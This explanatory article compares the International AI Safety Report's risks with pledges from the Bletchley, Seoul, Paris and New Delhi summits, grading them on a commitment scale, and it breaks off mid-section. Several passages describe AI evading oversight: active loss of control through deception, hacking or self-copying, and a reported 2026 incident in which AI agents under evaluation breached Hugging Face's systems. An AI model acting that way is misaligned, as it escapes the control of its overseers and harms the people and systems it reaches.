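# Systemic risks in the International AI Safety Report and the measures agreed against them

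## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what would count as a matching measure?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) surveys the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what harm it may cause, and which techniques might reduce that harm. Governments commissioned it in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chaired it, and 96 experts contributed. Bengio also chaired the second edition, the 2026 Report. The January 2025 edition ("the Report" from here on) covers risks from financial scams to human extinction, but makes no policy recommendations against them.

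The measures come from outside the Report. Governments have issued joint declarations at four AI summits: Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Companies have made promises at or around these summits, and some legislatures have passed laws. Few of these texts were written in response to the Report, and some predate it, so finding out which of its risks have an agreed response requires comparing the Report with these texts.

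### Who ordered it, and why it recommends nothing

At the first summit, held at Bletchley, the countries present, including China and the United States, agreed on 2 November 2023 to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio and supplied a secretariat. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarising existing research, with no new material and no policy or regulatory recommendations.

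The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules of procedure in February 2024. The Chair picks the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Governments nominate members to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and anyone who still objects may ask for a footnote or an appendix. The UK government cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, as one inspiration for the principles behind these rules.

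By January 2025 the panel had nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. China's nominee came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the American one from the Department of Commerce. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither governments nor industry had any influence over the content. That seems slightly overstated, since government nominees commented on the text and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. Under the rules, however, none of them could overrule Bengio.

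An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. It had 75 contributors and already used the same classes of risk, including the same six systemic risks. Ministers at Seoul and negotiators at Paris and New Delhi therefore had access to the list, and ignorance of it can hardly explain what those summits left out.

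The Report has been barred from making recommendations from the start, but Bengio and the other writers also give a reason of principle. They think policymakers should weigh the opportunities of AI against its risks and decide how much caution an uncertain risk deserves. The Report also leaves out the benefits of AI, which the writers call vast, so it covers only one side of that comparison. A panel with nominees from the United States, China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia would probably have struggled to agree on a text about regulation, though this is a guess about motives, and neither founding document mentions it. The absence of a recommendation doesn't mean the writers think a risk needs no response. They discuss techniques that developers could use and regulators could require, along with the limits of each.

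The Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT is one example. The Report also counts AlphaFold 3, a model for structural biology, because a model can qualify by handling many distinct tasks within one field. The Report excludes narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. It also excludes autonomous weapons, so even a strict treaty on them would not match anything on the Report's list.

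### Three classes of risk

Bengio and the other writers sort the risks by where the harm comes from. Malicious use covers harm that somebody intends: fake content that targets individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical attacks. Malfunctions cause harm that no user intends, and under this heading come unreliable output, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from the widespread deployment of AI and go beyond what any one model can do. There are six of them:

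- Labour market disruption is the prospect that general-purpose AI will automate so many tasks that large numbers of people lose their jobs or part of their wages.
- The AI R&D divide is the unequal spread of AI research and development between countries, largely a matter of who has computing power, which could deepen the dependence of much of the world on a few Western countries and China.
- Market concentration is the dominance of a few companies over general-purpose AI, and it can create single points of failure, components whose failure disrupts the whole system that depends on them (a flaw in one model, say, that banks and hospitals all use).
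- Environmental damage comes from the energy, water and raw materials that go into building and running AI's computing infrastructure.
- Loss of privacy happens when a model leaks personal information from its training data or from users' conversations, or when someone uses AI to infer sensitive facts about people.
- Copyright infringement is the use of protected works, in training a model or in its output, in breach of their owners' rights.

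Some of these risks have materialised more than others. The Report estimates that data centres and data transmission already account for about 1% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and that AI takes 10–28% of data centres' energy capacity. Mass unemployment is a forecast, and many economists expect new jobs to offset some or even all of the losses. Researchers had not found evidence of widespread privacy violations.

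The risk categories also overlap in places. A chatbot that leaks a patient's records has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and a stalker who uses a model to work out where someone lives is a malicious user. But the International AI Safety Report puts both cases under privacy, which it classes as a systemic risk.

### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report classes loss of control as a malfunction, not as a systemic risk. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This comparison still includes it because it is as large in scale as any of the six systemic risks, since some experts consider outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity plausible. It is also the risk for which governments and companies have written the most specific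 measures, so leaving it out would omit the best examples of detailed promises.

Classifying loss of control as a malfunction is open to argument. Most of the debate concerns "active" loss of control, in which an AI system hides what it is doing or makes itself hard to shut down. The International AI Safety Report gives two conditions for this. The system must have capabilities that would let it undermine human control, such as deception, hacking or copying itself. It must also use them, either because someone designed or told it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. A system that escapes control because it was told to has not really malfunctioned. In "passive" loss of control, people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to supervise, sometimes because a rival company or country is doing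 the same. This can happen without any system misbehaving, so it looks much like a systemic risk.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described agreement among experts that existing AI was not capable of undermining human control. Experts were split on the next several years, with some finding loss of control implausible and others likely. The statement about existing AI is now out of date. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts co-chaired by Bengio, examined the case. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system outside the laboratory.

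The UN panel and the Report define loss of control slightly differently. For the panel, it means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Report's definition adds the condition that there is no clear way to regain control. The incident does not meet this definition, because people did stop these agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it concludes that halting one incident gives no assurance about more capable systems.

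### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" to mean "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". A note at the start of section 2.3 distinguishes this from the term's meaning in the European Union's AI Act. According to the note, the Act applies the term to general-purpose models with a high impact on society, based on criteria such as the computing power used in training and the number of users. A systemic risk under the Act is therefore a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

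Because the two definitions differ, a law can impose strict duties concerning "systemic risk" without addressing risks to the labour market. Suppose ten thousand firms replace their call-centre staff with small, cheap models, none near the frontier. That is a systemic risk in the Report's sense but probably not in the EU sense. A single very capable model escaping its developer's control is a systemic risk in the EU sense but probably not in the Report's.

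### A scale for promises

A matching measure is an agreed action that specifies who must do what about a particular risk. "AI should benefit workers" is not one, because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. Many degrees of commitment lie between a statement like that and a law with fines, and this reference divides them into six levels. The scale was made for this reference, not taken from the Report or any government. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern jobs.

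| Level | Commitment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the risk | A declaration on AI with nothing in it about employment |
| 1 | A mention of the risk | Governments express concern about workers |
| 2 | Study or monitoring | An agency will count the jobs lost to AI each year |
| 3 | Voluntary action by a named actor | A company will retrain staff whose work it automates |
| 4 | Voluntary action with a test or trigger | The company will pay for retraining whenever it automates more than 5% of its posts in a year |
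| 5 | Enforceable duty | A law obliges the company to pay, and a regulator can fine it |

A promise counts as a matching measure at level 3 or above, where a named actor commits to doing something about the risk itself. Two real promises illustrate the boundaries between levels.

AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), they agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help policymakers and researchers understand the effect on jobs, skills and productivity. Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026) reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected the data to show which new skills workers will need. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta,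 Microsoft and several Indian firms, and they have until the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, to publish the data, according to *The Big Picture* (2026) by the consultancy The Asia Group.

This pledge is level 2 rather than level 3, even though it has named companies, a deadline and something definite to deliver, because the companies have promised only knowledge about the risk. Publishing the figures will not in itself protect workers, and nobody has yet undertaken in this pledge to do anything about lost jobs. That need not be a criticism. The International AI Safety Report lists limited international data on AI adoption among the main gaps in the evidence on jobs, and it reports little evidence about which interventions protect workers. A government that wanted to act would probably want such figures first.

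The Seoul commitments of May 2024, signed by sixteen companies, are a different kind of measure. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each company promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to assess whether a model has crossed them. If a model has, and no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

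That is level 4, because it has a test (whether the model has crossed the line) and an action that depends on the result. It falls short of level 5 because it is voluntary. Each company draws its own line, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. The text sets no penalty for breaking the promise.

Grades apply to individual promises, not whole documents. The same Seoul text also includes an undertaking to prioritise research on the societal risks of frontier AI, which is level 2. The promise not to deploy concerns "severe risks" in general. Whether it addresses loss of control, or any of the six systemic risks, depends on which risks a company includes in its frontier safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

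The scale is rough. A legal duty to file a short form once a year scores 5 but may achieve less than a serious promise at level 3. The scale also doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises, so a company that signed at Seoul and then published nothing would still have made a level 4 promise. And a measure can fail even when a company fully complies with it. A threshold depends on the tests used to check it, and the International AI Safety Report found that existing tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. A company could test its model in good faith, find it below the threshold, and release something dangerous.

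## What does the Report itself offer against each risk it names?

The Report's third chapter describes techniques for reducing risk. The sections on nine of the thirteen risks end with a list of pointers to relevant parts of that chapter, and these lists are a quick way to see where the Report has something to offer. The four risks without a list are all systemic: labour market disruption, the AI R&D divide, market concentration and environmental damage.

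In the table, "assessment" means finding and measuring risks, "training" means making a model behave better from the start, and "monitoring" means watching a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. "Privacy methods" are techniques for protecting personal data, and "overview" is the chapter's general survey of risk management.

| Class | Risk | Parts of chapter 3 on the list |
|---|---|---|
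| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals | Training, monitoring |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Assessment, monitoring |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Assessment, training, monitoring, privacy methods |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Assessment, training, monitoring |
| Malfunction | Unreliable output | Assessment, training, monitoring, privacy methods |
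| Malfunction | Bias | Assessment, monitoring |
| Malfunction | Loss of control | Overview, assessment, training, monitoring |
| Systemic | Labour market disruption | No list |
| Systemic | AI R&D divide | No list |
| Systemic | Market concentration | No list, but a pointer to chapter 3 in the text |
| Systemic | Environmental damage | No list |
| Systemic | Loss of privacy | Monitoring, privacy methods |
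| Systemic | Copyright infringement | Assessment, training, privacy methods |

The test is crude because a missing list could be an editorial oversight, and the section on market concentration does refer readers to chapter 3 for ways to make individual models less likely to fail. But four oversights in a row, all among the systemic risks, would be odd. Even though open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a way of releasing AI and not a risk in themselves, the section on them has a list.

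### Tools that work on a model

Chapter 3 is titled "Technical approaches to risk management", and most of the listed measures act on a model, its training data or its output. In adversarial training, for example, developers write inputs designed to make a model fail, then train the model to handle them. Monitoring tools flag harmful requests and answers while people use the system. To reduce privacy leaks, developers can delete personal details from the training data or use differential privacy, which limits how much information a model takes from that data. To reduce copyright infringement, they can filter out answers that closely resemble a protected work, or try "machine unlearning", which is meant to remove something a model has memorised, such as a passage from a Harry Potter book.

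The measures listed in the table give developers only a starting point, because all of them have serious weaknesses. The International AI Safety Report found no training method that reliably prevents even overtly unsafe output, and it says that moderately skilled users can often get round monitoring. Unlearning often leaves some of the targeted information behind and can damage the model's other abilities.

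Still, in each of these cases the developer knows roughly what to aim for, because the model is doing something it should stop doing. This is probably why privacy and copyright have lists even though they count as systemic risks. A leaked medical record or a copied chapter is a fault in what a model produces. But if a model translates contracts perfectly, translators may lose work even though the developer has no fault to correct. Retraining a model also can't make chips affordable for a poor country.

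The International AI Safety Report discusses "defence in depth", which means layering independent safeguards so that the others hold if one fails, as with vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. It describes this approach as helpful against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but "not generally sufficient" for more complex systemic risks. Chapter 3 discusses market concentration at some length, but mainly as an obstacle to managing other risks. For example, a company that banks and hospitals depend on may take more risks if it expects the government to rescue it, although the evidence for this effect is mixed.

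Loss of control is the only risk whose list includes the general overview, but the tools suit some versions of it better than others. According to the International AI Safety Report, researchers have paid particularly little attention to passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to systems they no longer supervise. They have also done little work on safeguards against somebody deliberately setting an AI system loose, according to the Report.

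### Could the listed practices reach wages or market shares?

In Chapter 3, the International AI Safety Report lists 26 risk-management practices in a table and presents them as help with "the broad range of risks" from general-purpose AI. The table doesn't limit them to malfunctions or malicious use, so it is fair to ask which of them could affect wages, market shares, or how much computing power a country has.

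An audit is a formal review, usually by an outsider, of whether an organisation complies with standards and policies. An auditor could check whether a company had kept a promise to retrain its staff, but only if the company had made one. Red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a system to find its weak points, has a clearer use. If a red team finds a flaw before release, the developer can fix it before it brings down every bank that relies on the model. But red-teaming doesn't reduce the developer's market share, and it can't detect a fall in wages.

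Risk thresholds, which the Seoul commitments also use, are more flexible. The International AI Safety Report mentions thresholds based on impact and reach as well as capabilities, and suggests that the number of private or business users could be a factor in future. A regulator could in principle set a threshold at a certain share of a country's hospitals relying on a single model. The thresholds that developers have voluntarily adopted, according to the Report, concern capabilities, such as how much a model helps people with basic scientific training make weapons.

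Much the same is true of if-then commitments, which tie particular safeguards to particular levels of capability. The invented level 4 promise about retraining has the same form, so one could be written about jobs. The difficulty is with the promised action, because a developer can hold back its own model or add safeguards to it, but it doesn't set pay at the companies that buy access. An employer or a government could make such a promise, but chapter 3 describes if-then commitments as something AI developers adopt.

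Safety cases fit even less well. In a safety case, the developer has to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. To do this for wages, the developer would have to predict how thousands of employers will use its model and what rival developers will release. According to the Report, the effect on workers will largely depend on how fast AI improves, how widely businesses adopt it, and how the demand for human labour responds. A single developer has some influence over the first two factors and almost none over the third.

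Incident reporting documents cases in which AI has directly or indirectly caused harm. It could help with single points of failure, since an outage that stops several hospitals at once would clearly qualify as an incident. Job losses are harder to report this way because it is difficult to separate the effect of AI from other changes in an economy. Incident reporting also would not cover a country's lack of computing power to train models, because that is not an incident.

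Some of the less technical practices do apply to wages. A labour ministry could carry out scenario analysis (working out plausible futures and how risks would arise in them) or impact assessments. The Report calls long-term impact assessments crucial for risks that appear only slowly, and its examples include labour markets and the environment, though not the R&D divide or market concentration. But these practices produce knowledge about a risk, which is level 2 on the scale of commitment.

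Among the practices for reducing risk, the most likely exception is a developer's choice of how to release a model. Releasing a model in stages may slow its adoption a little, and Bengio and the other writers think slower change would give workers more time to adapt. Publishing a model's weights lets people who could never afford to train one build on it. Training Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million in computing alone. The writers expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build applications, but they are unsure about the effect on competition among those that build the models.

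Open weights are at best a partial answer to the R&D divide, because researchers in poorer countries who use downloaded models still depend on the countries where developers make them. Publishing weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A policy of keeping weights private to guard against misuse could therefore widen the divide.

### Remedies with little evidence behind them

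Evidence is lacking on what protects workers when AI affects jobs, and the International AI Safety Report found limited evidence that retraining, the usual suggestion, works. AI might also change the skills employers want faster than training courses can follow, so even good results from retraining during earlier technological changes may not carry over. The Report suggests that policymakers track adoption in each sector, shifts in wages, new kinds of jobs and the skills employers ask for, which would show a government when to act but not what to do.

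The AI R&D divide differs from the other risks in that people have already tried several remedies. Governments and companies have widened access to computing power, paid for skills training in poorer countries and published models openly. The Report concludes that attempts to close the divide "have not been successful", but adds that they need a lot of money and time. It found no evidence that skills training leads to the production of significant AI models, and it leaves open whether new infrastructure would attract experts or go unused for lack of them. Large technology companies have announced data centres around the world, including a $1 billion project by Microsoft in Kenya, but the Report expresses doubt that these will meaningfully narrow the gap.

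The basic research on single points of failure is mostly missing. Nobody has an established method for modelling how a fault in one AI model would spread through the banks, hospitals and other organisations that use it, which makes it hard to design safeguards. The International AI Safety Report mentions technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, all of them costly and complex. These might make a dominant model more reliable, but they would not reduce its dominance. The Report also identifies a problem with helping smaller rivals, because funding that makes a small firm grow also makes it a more attractive purchase for a large one.

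Most of these passages report a lack of evidence, partly because general-purpose AI is so new, and they do not prove that nothing can work. A retraining scheme, for example, could succeed even though nobody has yet shown that such schemes do.

### Environmental damage is an exception

The environment section has no list either, yet Bengio and the other writers discuss more remedies there than for jobs, the R&D divide or market concentration:

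- Companies can run data centres on wind, solar or hydroelectric power, although limits on storage and transmission mean that these can't yet supply every data centre without interruption. Some companies have turned to nuclear power instead. Small modular reactors are one option, but they produce 2 to 30 times as much waste per unit of energy as large reactors.
- Carbon offsets let a company pay for emission cuts somewhere else. Technology firms have relied on them heavily to meet net-zero pledges, but it is hard to verify that the cuts would not have happened anyway.
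- Engineers can make chips, software and models more efficient.
- Operators can pause some work when electricity demand peaks, which can cut emissions by nearly 30% in some regions. This is no use for answering a user who is waiting for a reply.
- Data centres can recycle water, and power plants can use dry cooling. Recycling takes extra energy, and dry cooling makes power generation less efficient.
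- Sustainability impact assessments, limits on the resources used in training, and tradable energy budgets are further possibilities.

The last item is the only one that consists mostly of rules, and the writers give it a single sentence.

Most of the technical remedies were already in use by January 2025, and they were not enough. The energy needed per unit of computation was falling by an estimated 26% a year, while the amount of computation used to train AI was growing about fourfold a year. If both rates held across all AI training, its energy use would roughly triple each year (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). Greater efficiency may also undercut its own savings through a "rebound effect", in which AI becomes cheaper and people use more of it. Google reported a 37% rise in emissions from its energy use in 2023, despite its efforts on carbon-free power.

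The cross-reference test gives a misleading result here. Many techniques exist, but nothing seems to be in place that would make companies adopt them as fast as they build data centres.

### The evidence dilemma

The shortage of evidence leaves policymakers with what the Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on weak evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk. As an example of a sudden change, the Report gives cheating with AI at schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

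The Report describes two kinds of arrangement that may ease the dilemma. One triggers particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. These are essentially if-then commitments and safety cases, so they too work best where testing a model can supply the evidence. A laboratory can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but evidence about wages comes from labour statistics, and many people may already have lost their jobs by the time it is clear.

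The dilemma is sharpest for loss of control, where preparation could take years and nobody agrees on how likely the danger is. It is also real for jobs, since a government could pay to retrain people for occupations that AI then automates too. It seems a much weaker reason to wait on environmental risks. Researchers lack precise figures for AI's share of emissions, and forecasts vary widely, but data centres clearly use a great deal of energy, and AI is clearly increasing that use. For the R&D divide, waiting is unlikely to bring a sudden surprise, but catching up costs more each year as training becomes more expensive.

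### What the 2026 Report left out

In October 2025, the UK government published the first Key Update, a shorter report on developments since January. In its foreword, Bengio highlights new challenges in biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. None of these is one of the six systemic risks, though oversight is relevant to loss of control.

The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers two systemic risks, down from six. It keeps the section on labour market impacts and adds one on risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. According to a footnote, the January 2025 edition had a wider scope that included, for example, bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Market concentration and the AI R&D divide no longer have their own sections, and the footnote doesn't mention them.

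Some traces of both remain. In a foreword to the 2026 Report, the Indian minister Vaishnaw refers to concentration of power and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. Bengio and colleagues also report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure only the use of AI, however, and a country can use AI heavily without developing any.

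Bengio and colleagues made the change to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful review of the evidence is most useful there. They also wanted to complement other work on AI's broader effects, including that of the UN's scientific panel.

This division of work is reasonable, and it suits privacy and copyright fairly well because regulators and courts were already dealing with both. The reason for leaving environmental damage outside the definition is less clear. The January 2025 edition traced the growth in AI's energy use to the same increase in computing power that had made models more capable, so the damage arises at the frontier too. A similar argument applies to market concentration, because only a few companies can afford to train the most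 capable models. Handing a subject to the UN panel also doesn't guarantee that anyone will cover it. The panel's study of the Hugging Face incident concerned loss of control, which the 2026 Report already covers.

The new section on human autonomy covers "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. The January 2025 Report cited this tendency as one reason for concern about passive loss of control. It now appears among the systemic risks as well.

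The third chapter has changed too. It is now titled "Risk management", without the word "technical", and has a section on building societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues assume that safeguards will fail to prevent some AI-related incidents, so societies need ways to absorb the shock and recover. The examples in their executive summary are strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content, and building institutions that can respond to new threats.

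This lets a wider range of people do something about a risk. A hospital that can keep working when its AI system fails reduces the harm from a single point of failure, whatever the developer does and however concentrated the market is. The benefit for jobs is less obvious, because the examples in the summary all suit sudden incidents rather than gradual changes, such as a slow fall in translators' pay over ten years.

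## What have governments agreed at the AI summits and the United Nations?

Governments have issued five joint texts at the four AI summits, because Seoul had one for national leaders and another for ministers. None is legally binding, but they differ considerably in how much the signatories undertook to do. The verbs are usually a good guide, since governments that "resolve" to do something undertake more than those that "take note" of something.

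| Text | Date | Signatories | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Includes the US, the UK and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Includes the US and the UK, but not China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Includes the US and the UK, but not China |
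| Paris Statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Includes China; the US and the UK did not sign |
| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | 91 countries and international organisations | Includes the US, the UK and China |

The next table grades each text from 0 to 5 on each risk, based on its strongest passage about that risk, and lists the main verb behind the grade. A text gets a 1 where its signatories only welcome, encourage or note what others do, because they have promised nothing themselves. A promise to "promote" something also gets a 1 if nobody could check whether a government had kept it. The risk has to appear in some recognisable form, so general talk of "safe" AI does not count as a mention of loss of control.

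| Risk | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market disruption | 1 "affirm" | 0 | 1 "welcome" | 2 "recognize the need" | 1 "take note" |
| AI R&D divide | 1 "welcome" | 1 "call for" | 1 "are committed to" | 3 "have launched" | 1 "take note" |
| Market concentration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 "have affirmed" | 0 |
| Environmental damage | 0 | 1 "advocate for" | 1 "encourage" | 2 "welcoming" | 1 "underscore" |
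| Loss of privacy | 1 "affirm" | 1 "call for" | 1 "recognize" | 0 | 0 |
| Copyright infringement | 0 | 0 | 1 "recognize" | 1 "underline the need" | 0 |
| Loss of control | 2 "resolve" | 0 | 2 "plan to" | 0 | 0 |

Thirty of the 35 grades are 0 or 1. Only one reaches level 3, the lowest that counts as a matching measure.

### Bletchley and the most capable models

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, is mostly about frontier AI. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

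In response, the signatories resolved to cooperate "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. This is a commitment to study the risk, so it gets a 2. No country has to adopt any particular safety policy, though the agenda arguably merits a 3 because it includes each country developing its own, with governments collaborating "as appropriate". The signatories also said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged but did not oblige them to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

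The Bletchley Declaration gives far less space to the systemic risks. It lists employment, along with housing and transport, among the areas where people already use AI, and says that AI poses risks in those areas. This is just enough for a 1 on jobs, although the sentence could refer to biased hiring tools as easily as to mass unemployment. Privacy is one item in a long list of issues that need attention. On the R&D divide, the signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. The declaration mentions climate and clean energy only as problems that AI might help to solve, so environmental damage gets a 0. It does not mention market concentration or copyright.

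### Seoul's thresholds

Six months later a much smaller group of leaders signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They supported AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, affirms the importance of coordinating this work. The leaders also "note" the safety commitments that AI companies made at the same summit. The declaration itself scores 0 because it does not refer to humans losing control of AI, though a more lenient grader could give it a 2 for the institutes' research.

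The leaders also called for cooperation to protect privacy and to bridge "AI and digital divides between and within countries", and they advocated policies that promote environmentally sustainable AI. These passages set out aims but don't specify who would pursue them or how, so each gets a 1.

Ministers met at the AI Seoul Summit the next day. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains the most detailed account of loss of control in any of the five texts. The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it can evade human oversight, or tends to do so, including by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This is close to what the International AI Safety Report calls active loss of control. The ministers did not discuss passive loss of control,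 although they wanted safeguards to include the capacity for "meaningful human oversight".

They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, meaning levels at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without suitable safeguards. The criteria for assessing a model could include its capabilities and tendencies, how well its safeguards resist attack, the setting in which people use it, and its reach.

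A level 4 commitment needs a threshold and an action that follows when a model crosses it. In the Ministerial Statement, ministers planned to work on the threshold but did not specify the action. A government could therefore help define a dangerous level of capability and see a model pass it without having promised to act. Without a specified action, the plan counts as research, so the statement is rated level 2. The companies' promise at the same summit reached level 4.

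Ministers also did not commit to the deadline. They had only "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the Paris summit. The Paris Statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds and no reference to the plan, though governments may have pursued the idea elsewhere.

On jobs, the ministers in Seoul welcomed "collaborative efforts to explore measures" for retraining the workforce. This wording does not commit them to any retraining, and the stated purpose was to raise innovation and productivity, not to protect people who lose their jobs. On the environment, they encouraged companies to consider the energy and resources they use, and suggested low-power chips and cleaner data centres. Copyright appears for the first time, as one of the legal frameworks that governments should consider alongside investment and research.

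The R&D divide was the hardest risk to grade. The ministers were "committed to promoting AI education", including through capacity-building, to help bridge the divides. This commitment would normally earn a 3 because it identifies who will act, but it has no programme, amount or date, so almost any government could claim to have kept it. The ministers were also committed to giving small firms and start-ups easier access to AI resources, which could help a little against market concentration. But they presented this as support for innovation and did not mention the power of large companies.

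### Paris turns to jobs, energy and access

The Canadian government's copy of the statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64, so some may have signed later. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

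The Paris priorities include reducing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work and making AI sustainable. These correspond to the four risks for which the International AI Safety Report has no list of pointers to its technical chapter: the R&D divide, market concentration, labour market disruption and environmental damage. The match could be a coincidence, but it shows that governments can put these risks on an agenda even when scientists have few techniques to offer against them.

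The Paris Statement refers briefly to market concentration in one of its priorities, which is to make innovation thrive by creating the right conditions and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". The phrase is hard to parse, but presumably it means that avoiding concentration would drive the recovery. The three delivery points after the priorities cover public interest AI, energy and jobs, but not market concentration, and the statement doesn't require anyone to act on it. Its grade of 1 is still the highest for market concentration in the table. The statement does not mention the related danger of single points of failure.

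On jobs, the signatories "recognize the need" for more shared knowledge about AI's effects, through a network of observatories that would help governments anticipate changes in workplaces, training and education. This is weaker than a promise to set up the observatories, and the statement gives no number, host or date, so a score of 2 is slightly generous. Even a good network would only help governments learn sooner which jobs were disappearing, and the signatories did not say what they would do with that information.

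The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Agence Europe reported that the agency would steer the observatory, and that the summit also launched a coalition for sustainable AI meant to bring together leading companies. The signatories described their discussion of AI and energy as the first at a summit. That seems to give the Seoul summit too little credit, since ministers there had already written about energy use and commended the work of the Korean and British co-chairs on "sustainability and resilience".

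Only the R&D divide gets a grade of 3. The Paris Statement reports that "founding members" have launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, intended to support projects in data, model development, computing power, talent and financing. A country needs these to develop AI, not only to use it, so the platform fits the R&D divide better than most promises about "digital divides" do. The main reservation about the grade is that level 3 requires a named actor, and the Statement doesn't list the founding members.

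The signatories barely mentioned the severe risks that dominated Bletchley. They commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to "keep addressing" were those to the integrity of information. They included intellectual property in a list of questions for "a global reflection", so copyright scores 1. They did not mention privacy, although they referred several times to human rights in general.

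In Seoul, ministers said they looked forward to the publication of the International AI Safety Report and resolved to work together on future reports of that kind. The report was published the month before the Paris summit, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions it.

### New Delhi "takes note"

Counts of the New Delhi endorsers vary, mostly because countries kept joining. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*. An Indian embassy's copy of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates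 from between those two reports.

This comparison uses the figure of 91 from the 16–31 March issue of New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine. If the 91 still include only the two organisations on the embassy's list, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, the other 89 are countries. That would also explain why Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the total as 89 countries and the EU.

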